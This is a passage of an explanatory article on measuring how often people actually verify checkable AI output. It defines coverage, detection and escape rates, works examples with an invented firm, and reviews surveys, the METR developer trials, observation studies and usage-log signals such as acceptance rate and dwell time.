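# Measuring how much checkable AI output is actually checked

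## What it means for AI output to be checked, and what has to be counted

People can check much of what AI systems produce. A programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up a case cited in a draft. Only measurement can show whether they do so and, separately, how many errors they find. Researchers and companies ask users about their habits, read usage logs and review records, plant known errors, and recheck random samples of finished work. Each method measures a different quantity, and many of the conflicting figures about checking come from confusing these quantities.

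Much current practice assumes that AI assistance is safe where people can check its output, and the measurements test that assumption. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk systems be provided to users in a form that lets human overseers detect anomalies. In March 2026 the New York courts adopted a model rule requiring anyone who files a document prepared with AI to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analysed the state's official rules and guidelines on AI and concluded that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection. A version of the claim also appears in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Why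 I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives as one of its reasons that evaluating work is easier than generating it.

The fact that people can check an output doesn't mean they do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults. It found that 88% of Google's AI summaries cited three or more sources, but users clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. That 1% is not the share of summaries that people verified, because some of the other visitors will have already known the answer or cared little about it, and Pew matched clicks only against the first three cited links. Still, users rarely clicked a cited link, which is the most obvious way to check a summary.

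Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks from their own work, without telling them in advance that the study was about verification. Participants often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them. Neither of the two who used Google's Gemini used its double-check function. Studies of what users do in real settings are only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or confined to artificial tasks.

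### Terms

*Checkable output* is AI output whose correctness someone could establish by known means with reasonable time and effort. This limit excludes a lot of output. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Some checks can show that a problem has a solution but not that it has none. Tracing a proposed path through a maze shows whether that path works, but, as *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out, a path that fails does not show that the maze has no solution.

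People disagree about how much output meets the definition. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* rejects the view that checking is generally easy. It argues that close research into almost any object in the house would turn up flaws that were well worth fixing but that the buyer never noticed, because they didn't know where to look. On this view, people will overlook flaws in AI work for the same reason. This is a reason to define checkable output narrowly and to expect some checks to fail even within that definition.

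A *check* is an act by a person or a tool that could have revealed an error before anyone used the output. Reading a paragraph for tone does not check its figures, and clicking "approve" in a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code for its user) is not by itself a check. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that are checked to a stated depth. The *detection rate* is the share of checked wrong outputs that the checker recognises as wrong.

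The *catch rate* is the share of all wrong outputs that checking stops. It equals coverage of the wrong outputs multiplied by the detection rate. A wrong output that someone accepts and uses is an *escaped error*, and the *escape rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Unlike the catch rate, which describes only the checking, the escape rate also depends on how often the AI errs, so a careless user of a very accurate system can have a lower escape rate than a careful user of a poor one.

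Coverage can be high while detection is low, because people can easily miss errors in output they check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed a researcher who opened a paper through a research chatbot but still believed the tool's mistaken label, "systematic review", and discarded the paper because of it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, read 621 diary entries by 207 software students and found that many lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with AI-written code. Some committed code that appeared to work, and its errors surfaced only when the program ran. Requiring everyone to check would raise coverage among such students but might do little to improve detection.

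### The escape formula

Let N be the number of outputs, e the share of them that are wrong, c the coverage of wrong outputs, and d the detection rate. Then:

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

The example from here on is an invented firm that receives 10,000 AI outputs a month, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. Staff check 200 (40%) of the wrong outputs and recognise 120 (60%) of those as wrong. The catch rate is therefore 24% (120 of 500). The other 380 errors escape, which gives an escape rate of 3.8% (380 of 10,000), whether staff discard the 120 they caught or repair and use them.

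In a survey, 80% of the firm's staff say they always check. If everyone handled an equal share of the output and those 80% did what they say, coverage would be at least 80%. A manager who put 80% into the formula and assumed every check succeeds would expect 100 escaped errors a month, about a quarter of the true number.

Better coverage and better detection have different limits. If the staff checked every wrong output but still recognised only 60% of them, 200 errors would escape. If they recognised every error they looked at but still checked only 40% of the wrong outputs, 300 would escape. Naito uses a nearly identical expression, volume times error probability times the chance of missing an error, but its single detection term combines outputs nobody reviewed with errors that reviewers overlooked. That is enough to count escaped errors, but not to decide whether to find more time for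 reviewers or to train them better.

In the formula, c must be coverage of the *wrong* outputs because people do not choose what to check at random. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This habit works well when errors look odd. Suppose the firm's staff check 40% of the wrong outputs and only 20% of the correct ones. Coverage of all output is then 21%, and using that figure in the formula would give 437 escapes instead of 380.

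When errors look ordinary, the overall checking rate instead underestimates how many escape. If staff checked 40% of all output but only 20% of the wrong outputs, the estimate based on the overall rate would again be 380 escapes, but the true number would be 440. Kelley and colleagues warn of this case, in which people skip verification because the output contains only hard-to-spot errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag, a distinction that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from human factors research. In the formula, automation bias can lower c, when people see no need to look, and d, when they look and explain the error away.

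### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time, so complete coverage is not always the right aim. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the condition under which review is worthwhile. Let r be the loss from reviewing an output, L the loss from an error, e the probability that an output is wrong before review, and h the probability that it is still wrong afterward. Review has the lower expected loss when r + hL < eL, or equivalently r < (e − h)L. In the invented firm, a review that catches 60% of errors reduces the probability of an error from 5% to 2%. A three-minute review of every output is therefore worthwhile only if an uncaught error loses the firm more than 100 minutes.

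*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model in which a worker is more likely to find a defect the longer they search a draft. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective (5 divided by 590). Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets defects through at a rate of 0.85% regardless of the AI's quality, because they check a better system less. Until the AI is good enough to use unchecked, improving it therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the rate of escaped defects. That rate stays exactly constant because of the assumed search curve; Lijo reports that it drifts under other curves.

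In practice few workers know the true error rate. Where the AI errs often, a worker in this model who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes a task at first, but loses 33.5 minutes once the later consequences are counted. Lijo also tried the comparison on an AI reviewer, though this is little direct evidence about people. When given the understated error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

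Reviewing time also limits coverage. At three minutes each, the firm's 10,000 monthly outputs need 500 hours of review, so staff with 200 hours available can review at most 40% of them. Naito shows that a workload growing at a compound rate must eventually outgrow reviewing time that increases by a fixed amount each year, and also notes that institutions see only the errors they catch. Suppose the firm's monthly output doubles to 20,000 while reviewing time stays fixed, and coverage of wrong outputs drops from 40% to 20%. The staff still catch 120 wrong outputs, now out of 1,000, so the record of caught errors stays the same while escapes rise from 380 to 880.

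In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this sort of gap to widen, because the cost of producing output falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They argue that it becomes privately rational for firms to use unverified output, because other people bear much of the risk. The break-even rule should therefore include the losses an error causes clients and the public. A firm that counts only its own losses will find less checking worthwhile.

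### Choices to make before measuring

#### The unit and the denominator

The unit may be a suggestion, a command, a pull request (a bundle of code changes proposed for a shared project), a citation or a whole answer. If a writer looks up one of the ten citations in a report, coverage is 100% when counted by report but 10% when counted by citation. The error rate also depends on the unit. If 5% of citations are wrong and the errors are independent, about 40% of ten-citation reports contain at least one wrong citation. The sensible unit is usually whatever someone accepts or rejects separately, and e, c and d must all refer to it.

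Analysts must also say whether they count the outputs the tool showed or only those people used. Suppose a coding assistant shows a developer 1,000 suggestions in a week, and she accepts 300 and runs tests on 60 of those. She tested 20% of the suggestions she used, or 6% of those she saw. An analyst who also counts the 700 dismissed suggestions as checked, reasoning that she must have read them, would report for the same week that she checked 76% of the suggestions she saw.

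The denominator of the escape rate is the number of outputs used. The denominator of the catch rate is the number of wrong outputs the developer might have used, including those she rejected, because excluding them would leave out the errors she caught. A rejection counts as a catch only if she recognised an error, since she may just have disliked the style.

#### The depth of the check

Four levels cover most cases, and a citation in a legal draft illustrates them:

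- Opened: the lawyer follows the link and sees that a page loads.
- Read: the lawyer reads the cited decision and compares it with what the draft attributes to it.
- Tested: the lawyer runs the citation through a legal database, which confirms that the case exists and is still good law.
- Independently redone: a second lawyer researches the question without the draft and compares the results.

The levels cannot be strictly ranked by quality. A database lookup may take less effort than reading the decision and catch invented cases more reliably, but it will not reveal that the draft misstates what the court held. Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams observes that nothing in a draft points to the controlling precedent it leaves out, so a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the research. In a study that counts reading as the check, the detection rate for omissions is therefore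 likely to be near zero.

People call a wide range of practices checking. In the student interviews reported in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one student redid calculations by hand, another went back to the original sources, and a third ran the code. A fourth counted agreement between different AI tools' answers as checking. All four could honestly say yes if asked whether they check.

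#### Checks by another AI

The definition above counts a tool's check if it could have revealed the error. This can include checks by AI systems, which now review a good deal of AI-written code. Naito objects that a probabilistic verifier needs verifying too, and that a person who approves work because the verifier passed it certifies something nobody has reviewed. Catalini and colleagues add that AI systems share blind spots, so one may miss errors that another makes.

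If an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each recognise 60% of the errors they see, and miss errors independently of each other, together they recognise 84%. If both miss the same errors, the pair does no better than either alone. It therefore makes sense to count AI checks separately from human checks, give them their own detection rate, and measure how far the errors they miss overlap with those that staff miss.

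#### Stakes

An overall catch rate can hide which errors get through. Suppose 50 of the invented firm's 500 wrong outputs could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose or a wrong payment. If staff catch 45 of these and 75 of the rest, their catch rate is 24%. If they catch 5 of the dangerous errors and 115 of the rest, the rate is still 24%, but 45 dangerous errors get through each month instead of 5.

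To some extent, people already decide how much to check by what is at stake. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they do not check unimportant tasks, and under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion, which Williams discusses, lawyers should fit the amount of verification to the tool and the task. Studies should therefore class outputs by stakes and measure e, c and d separately for each class. Researchers should assign the classes beforehand, according to how much harm an undetected error could do, so that the results cannot influence the sorting.

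### Which method measures which quantity

No single method supplies all the terms of the formula, but two together can set an upper limit on the catch rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often the machine is known to err, and notes that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. In the invented firm, staff reject 120 of 10,000 outputs, or 1.2%, while 5% are wrong. The catch rate is therefore at most 24%, even if every rejection is justified.

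| Method | What it measures | In the invented firm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | The share of people who say they check, with their methods and reasons | 80% "always" check | What they do; the difference is the self-report gap |
| Usage logs | The acceptance rate (the share of suggestions or requests that users accept), dwell time (the time between an output's appearance and the user's action on it), and coverage for acts that the software records | Clicks, test runs, seconds before acceptance | Whether the output was right, and whether the user read it |
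| Review records and published mistakes | Errors that reviewers caught, and some that escaped | The 120 catches | The number of escapes that nobody noticed |
| Planted errors (known errors that someone inserts on purpose) | The catch rate for those errors, and the detection rate if records also show which ones staff checked | 24%, if staff treat planted errors like natural ones | Whether they catch natural errors, the AI's own, at the same rate |
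| Audit sample (a random selection of accepted outputs that experts recheck thoroughly and independently) | The escape rate | About 3.8% | Whether a check failed or never took place |

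## Asking people how much they check, and comparing their answers with what they do

A survey is the quickest way to learn about checking, and it can include people whose software keeps no useful records. Researchers can also ask respondents why they don't check. But respondents may forget what they did, exaggerate how careful they are, or understand "check" differently from the researcher. The share of people who say they check is therefore a poor measure of how much checkable output is actually checked.

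### What surveys report

Results vary widely across surveys from 2025 and 2026. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium questioned students and workers in April 2026. *AI chatbots* (2026), from the security software company F-Secure, reports a survey of consumers in the United States and the United Kingdom from the same month. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of software engineers and their managers by LeadDev. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a December 2025 poll by Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder.

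The largest study is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025). The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports the study's worldwide result and a total sample of over 48,000 people in 47 countries.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | 837 workers and 899 students who use AI | How often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by checking sources | Workers: always 20%, usually 24%, sometimes 31%, rarely 15%, never 10%. Students: 15%, 28%, 37%, 15%, 4% |
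| F-Secure | 1,045 to 1,165 AI users, depending on the question | How often they check chatbot answers | Regularly 29.9%, only sometimes 34.6%, rarely or never 35.5% |
| LeadDev, in Kerner | 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe | Whether developers manually review AI-generated code before merging it | 82% say they review most or all of it |
| Resume Now, in CPA Practice Advisor | 1,012 employed US adults | How often they review AI output before using it | Every time 40%, most of the time 25%, only when something seems off 17%, usually trust it as is 18% |
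| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers | Whether they have relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy | 57% in Australia, 66% worldwide |

The share of people who check ranges from a fifth to more than four fifths across the rows. Some of this variation comes from differences between the populations, but much of it comes from the questions.

### How the wording changes the figure

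Even within one set of answers, the share of people who count as checking depends on the cut-off. Among the King's College London workers, 20% say they always check, 44% usually or always, and 75% at least sometimes. The cut-off also changes which group looks more careful. Workers are ahead of students if only "always" counts (20% against 15%), but students are ahead if "usually" and "sometimes" count too (80% against 75%).

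Reports add more confusion when they reword survey answers. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) describes the 43% of students who usually or always check as doing so "regularly", and uses "often" in its headline. F-Secure also uses "regularly" for its 29.9%. A reader comparing the two reports might conclude that students are much more careful than chatbot users in general, but the two figures come from different answer scales.

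The University of Melbourne and KPMG item can count a worker who once pasted in an unchecked figure but otherwise tests everything, because that worker has relied on AI output without evaluating it. The 57% and 66% are therefore not the share of workers who don't check, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the share who do.

People may also be less likely to admit that they skip checking when they have to tick a box than when they place themselves on a scale. In the F-Secure survey, 70.1% of users said they check only sometimes, rarely or never. Most of them have presumably relied on an unchecked answer at some point, yet only 30.9% ticked that behaviour in a list of risky ones. Respondents tend to skim long lists, and "sometimes" is easier to admit than "I relied on it without checking".

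The answer "when something seems off" is harder to classify. Resume Now counts the 17% who chose it among the 35% of workers who rarely or only occasionally review AI output. But these people may glance at everything and look closely at whatever seems odd. Without that option, some of them would probably say they check every time. F-Secure asked about nearly the same habit, but in terms of not checking, and 47.3% of users said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. The two samples differ, but the gap between the two figures suggests that surveys can easily over- or undercount this habit.

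Few of the questions show how thoroughly people check. LeadDev's 82% is weak evidence of thorough checking, because 58% of respondents in the same survey said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. They were also describing their organisations' developers in general, and only 22% said their organisations track the defects that escape review, so few could have compared their impression with a record. Among F-Secure's users who check, 76.8% search online, 53.5% rely on their own knowledge, and one in five ask the same chatbot again.

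It can also be unclear how many people a percentage is based on. The percentages for Resume Now's four answers about reviewing add up to 100%, although 59% of its sample said they had not used AI for work. Either only users got the question, which would leave about 400 people, or some people who had not used AI for work answered it anyway. In the same poll, 52% said AI plays some role in their working week, but only 40% said they had used AI tools for work.

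Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey measures the share of people who check, while coverage is the share of outputs that get checked. Surveys therefore overstate coverage if heavy users check less, as F-Secure's results suggest they do. Among weekly chatbot users, 44.1% don't question an answer that sounds right, compared with 58.1% of those who use chatbots several times a day. In the invented firm, where 80% of staff say they always check, suppose the other 20% produce half the AI output and check none of it. Coverage would then be 50% even if everyone told the truth.

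Commercial sponsorship is a reason to look closely at these surveys, but it doesn't show whether a figure is too high or too low. CodeRabbit gains if readers believe human reviewers are overloaded, yet the 82% figure makes manual review look normal. The exact question, all the answer options and the number of respondents are more useful for judging a figure, and King's College London publishes all three. F-Secure describes its 35.5% in one place as users who rarely or never check answers that sound confident and in another as users who rarely or never check answers in general, which would be different survey questions.

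### How well people judge their own AI-assisted work

None of these surveys compares what people said with what they did. The most detailed comparison for AI-assisted work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it concerns speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bug fixes and new features, which took an average of two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task.

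The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and noted how long each task took, including the time spent on any changes a reviewer later requested.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

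log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. Including F corrects for difficulty, which matters because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Comparing average times directly would have given a slowdown of 34%. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means tasks took 19% longer.

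Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. It actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. Among outside forecasters, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

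The developers' notes of how long each task took, which the trial used as its measure of time, agree with the recordings. For tasks with both, the slowdown is 24% by the notes and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers' forecasts also correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and AI did not slow them on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. They misjudged the average effect across many tasks, which required them to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. This suggests that a survey of checking should ask about one particular piece of work rather than for a general judgement.

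#### What the trial recorded about checking

In the exit survey, 75% of developers said they typically read every line of the AI-generated code they used. The other options were skimming the code, or checking only that its outputs were correct without reading it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, according to data from Cursor. The researchers also labelled developers' activities in 44 usable recordings of work with AI allowed, and found that they spent about 9% of the time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

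Eleven minutes may be enough to read 40 lines but not 1,000, so the 9% neither confirms nor contradicts the 75%. The trial measured speed and showed that people misjudged their AI-assisted work, but it did not measure whether they checked as much as they said they did. To measure that, someone would have to go through the recordings, find each block of AI code that a developer kept, and record whether all of it appeared on the screen and for how long.

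#### The dispute about experience

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Willison argued that the slowdown mainly reflects a steep learning curve. More than half the developers had never used Cursor, and the one with over 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with similar or less experience with their tools.

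The dispute is about why AI slowed the developers. Someone who is slower because they are still learning, but feels faster, has still misjudged their speed. The evidence about experience also included a mistaken self-report. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers about using Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Adding this developer's tasks to the experienced group reduces that group's estimated speed-up from about 25% to about zero.

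#### The 2026 follow-up and survey

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR does not trust either estimate. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made the selection worse.

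METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than the first trial found a year earlier. The 39-point error from 2025 therefore applies to one group of people using one generation of tools, and it would be wrong to subtract it from later claims. Task time, which worked well as a measure in the first trial, is also less reliable with the newer tools, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

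In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Two of the value questions should have had roughly the same answers, but the results differed noticeably. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR thinks this knowledge may have made them more accurate, but it could also have made them too cautious.

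METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could look at public work done with AI for only two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey also has a selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Participants also described how they review AI work, but METR has not analysed those answers. To show a checking gap, the answers would have to be compared with some record of what the same people did.

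### Watching people check

Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study of 16 academic researchers, described earlier, comes closer to a direct comparison. Each participant thought aloud for 30 minutes while the team recorded the screen, then answered questions for about 15 minutes. This let the team hear what participants believed about verification and see what they did.

Participants in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study called verification essential to academic rigour, and nine said they did not trust chatbots. Yet six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4v, a version that can process images, and decided that the difference didn't matter. The escape formula assumes that people stop every error they recognise. Survey designers should therefore ask people what they did about the last error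 they found, as well as whether they found one.

Another participant had already received inaccurate quotations from the chatbot, so she checked the second of four quotations in a response. She found its parts in the paper and didn't check the other three, yet she could honestly say that she checks quotations. The team says that a successful check produces a "state of trust".

Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information in a paper, thesis or other research. A half-hour recording cannot show whether they checked later. If they did, an observer who marked those outputs as unchecked would have exaggerated the gap between what participants said and what they did. An observer has to follow an output until someone uses or discards it, which may be weeks later.

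The study shows several ways in which people's checking differs from what they say they do, but not how large the difference is, because the team did not count outputs and checks. The participants were also volunteers who knew someone was watching, and explaining their choices aloud may have made them check more than usual.

### How to run a survey that observation can correct

#### Ask about one output

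"How often do you check?" requires people to define a check, recall months of work and average it. A better question fixes the output and lets the respondent choose the act: "Think of the last AI output you used in work that you sent to someone else. What did you do before using it?" The answers can follow the levels of depth set out earlier:

- I used it as it was.
- I read it through.
- I opened a source that it cited.
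- I compared it with a source.
- I ran it or tested it.
- I redid the work separately.
- I don't remember.

Respondents should be able to choose more than one answer. Becker and colleagues' exit question is well designed in some ways, since it covers a fixed period, concerns only code that developers used, and separates reading from skimming. But because it asks what people "typically" did, they may still describe what they intended to do.

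If each person answers about one output, analysts should weight the answers by how many outputs each person uses. Otherwise someone who uses AI twice a month counts as much as someone who uses it 200 times. Where logs exist, picking the output at random from the log is better than asking about the last one of the day, when the person may have been unusually hurried.

#### Ask for evidence

Following up with "Which source or test did you use, and what did you change as a result?" makes it harder for people to give a vague yes. Someone who opened a court decision can usually name it, and someone who ran a test can say whether it passed. Some people who did check may still be unable to answer, especially after a few days, so researchers should survey people soon after they use the output.

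It also helps if the survey is anonymous or run by an outside organisation. In the Resume Now poll, 15% of workers said they had used AI privately without telling their manager. These workers are unlikely to describe that work in a questionnaire from their employer, and nobody else can review it as AI output.

#### Observe a random subsample

To test how accurate the answers are, the researcher records some randomly chosen respondents at work, with their consent. The recording has to come before the survey, which then asks each person about an output that appears in their recording, so that the answer and the recording cover the same event.

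Becker and colleagues' labelling shows how much effort this takes. Labellers went through 143 hours of video, about 29% of the developers' working time, and marked activities to within about ten seconds. They had separate labels for reading an AI suggestion, accepting it, rejecting it and cleaning up the code afterwards. The researchers excluded broken or mismatched recordings and those where developers had used AI against the rules, which left 84 hours. A study of checking needs at least one more label, for whether the person looked at something outside the AI's answer that could have exposed an error.

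#### Correct the answers

Suppose the invented firm asks 400 of its staff the new questions. Of these, 240 (60%) say they compared the output with a source or tested it, fewer than the 80% who say they always check. Only 200 (50%) can name the source or test. The firm has recorded 100 of the 400, chosen at random. Of these, 50 name a source or test, and the recordings show that 40 of the 100 compared the output with a source or tested it.

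Suppose everyone uses the same number of outputs. The observed ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, and the corrected coverage is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The ratio for the old question about "always" checking would be 40/80, or 0.5. With the firm's detection rate of 60%, the uncorrected 80% would give an estimate of 260 escaped errors a month. The corrected 40% gives 380, which is the true number if staff check right and wrong outputs equally often.

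A slightly longer formula shows where the errors in people's answers lie. Let q be the share who name a source or test, a the share of those people who really checked, and b the share of everyone else who checked anyway:

coverage = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If the recordings show checks by 38 of the 50 people who named something and by 2 of the 50 who did not, then a is 76%, b is 4% and coverage is again 40%. Calculating a and b separately is useful because they reveal different mistakes, which need different remedies. A low a means that people claim checks they did not make, while a high b suggests that they forget checks or do not understand the question.

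The 100 recordings alone would also have given 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Adding the other 300 survey answers reduces the margin to about 7. The improvement depends on how well the answers distinguish people who checked from people who did not, and if a and b were equal, the survey would add nothing. The survey is more useful for departments or months without recordings, but using it there assumes that a and b are the same there.

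### When the correction fails

The ratio of actual to reported checking may well change when the stakes of answering do. Suppose the firm's managers announce that they will discipline staff who do not check, and the share naming a source rises from 50% to 70%. Applying the old ratio of 40% to 50% gives an estimate of 56% coverage, but if staff have only learned what to write, true coverage is still 40%. The firm therefore needs new recordings after any change in rules, training or tools, which is when managers most want to know whether checking has improved.

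The subsample must also resemble everyone else. Suppose the firm's lawyers and marketers each use half the output, and half of each group name a source. The lawyers check 48% of their outputs and the marketers 32%, which makes 40% overall. If only lawyers agree to be recorded, the firm will estimate 48%. METR's second trial had a serious version of this problem, because the missing people and tasks were related to the effect it was meant to measure. Staff who know they skip checks have a similar reason to refuse recording, or to save their most careless work for when they aren't being recorded.

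Those who agree may check more carefully than usual, which makes their answers look more truthful than other people's and makes the ratio too high. Visani Scozzi and colleagues reduced this risk by revealing their interest in verification only afterwards, with an ethics committee's approval. An employer has less freedom to do this and may do better to use records its software already keeps.

Recordings can also make the ratio too low. A pharmacist who recognises a wrong dose from memory has checked it, but a screen recording won't show it. More than half of F-Secure's users who check said they rely on their own knowledge, and people also consult books, colleagues and their phones. Interviewing participants while they watch the recording can recover some of these checks, though it brings back some of the problems of self-report.

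Finally, an accurate checking rate for all output can be the wrong figure for the escape formula, which uses the rate for wrong outputs. In the earlier example of staff who check wrong outputs more often than correct ones, an accurate correction would give the overall rate of 21%, however many recordings the firm made, but the rate for wrong outputs is 40%. To get the 40%, the observer would have to identify which recorded outputs were wrong, and at the firm's 5% error rate, a sample of 100 would contain only about five.

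## Reading acceptance rates, edits and dwell time from usage logs

Many AI tools already record what their users do with each output. These logs can cover months of ordinary work without relying on users' memories or filming them. But they contain only clicks, keystrokes and times. Analysts have to infer from these whether anyone checked the output, because the same click can follow careful reading or no reading at all.

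### The events and the rates built from them

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, describe Clover, a code completion tool they built to record how students handle AI suggestions. Earlier studies had sometimes used different names for the same behaviour, or one name for several behaviours, so the team drew up a single list of events:

- Shown: a suggested line of code appears in the editor.
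- Accepted with Tab: the student presses one key and leaves the line as it is.
- Accepted slowly: the student types out the suggested line character by character.
- Accepted, then modified: the student presses Tab and immediately edits the line.
- Accepted, then deleted: the student presses Tab and immediately removes the line.
- Ignored: the student types something else, runs the program or clicks elsewhere.
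- Run: the student runs the program and sees which tests pass.

Coding agents produce further events when the user approves or refuses a permission request, accepts or rejects a plan, or interrupts the agent while it works.

Most of the rates divide one of these counts by the number of suggestions shown:

acceptance rate = (accepted with Tab + accepted slowly) / shown

rejection rate = (modified + deleted + ignored) / shown

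dwell time = time of the user's first action − time the suggestion appeared

The acceptance rate can vary widely with the definition of acceptance. In a lab session with Clover, the average student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged, typed out 1.3, modified 17.7, deleted 0.6 and ignored 36.3. By Clover's definition, the students accepted about 25%. Counting every press of Tab as an acceptance would raise the figure to about 50%. The acceptance rate of under 44% in METR's 2025 trial is hard to compare with either figure without knowing how the software treated edits.

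Even a careful definition of acceptance can be inconsistent. Students typed out 71 suggestions in full and changed 53 of them straight afterwards. Clover counts those 53 as acceptances, but it counts a line accepted with Tab and then changed as a rejection.

Each signal says something about checking, but each has other possible causes:

| Signal | What it can show about checking | What else can produce it |
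|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | The user read the output and found nothing wrong | Habit, or a plan to test it later |
| Edited after acceptance | The user read at least part of it | A change of style, or adapting a correct line to a new purpose |
| Deleted after acceptance | The user recognised an error | A change of mind, or accepting a line only to see how it looks |
| Ignored or refused | The user recognised an error | The user never read it, or already knew what to write |
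| Long dwell time | The user read it closely | Confusion, or a coffee break |
| Program or tests run | The user tested it | The agent ran the tests itself, or the tests don't cover the error |
| Agent interrupted | The user was watching and saw a mistake | The agent was slow, or the user wanted something else |

Dwell time is more useful for ruling out a check than for confirming one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words between one user message and the next, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A user who replies after one minute can have read only about a tenth of that word for word. A 20-minute gap is long enough to read all of it, but the user may have spent that time on something else.

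### How timing and habit change the acceptance rate

Researchers have counted acceptances since the first code completion tools appeared. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study of GitHub Copilot in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, because models have improved and because a tool's acceptance rate also depends on design choices unrelated to the quality of its suggestions.

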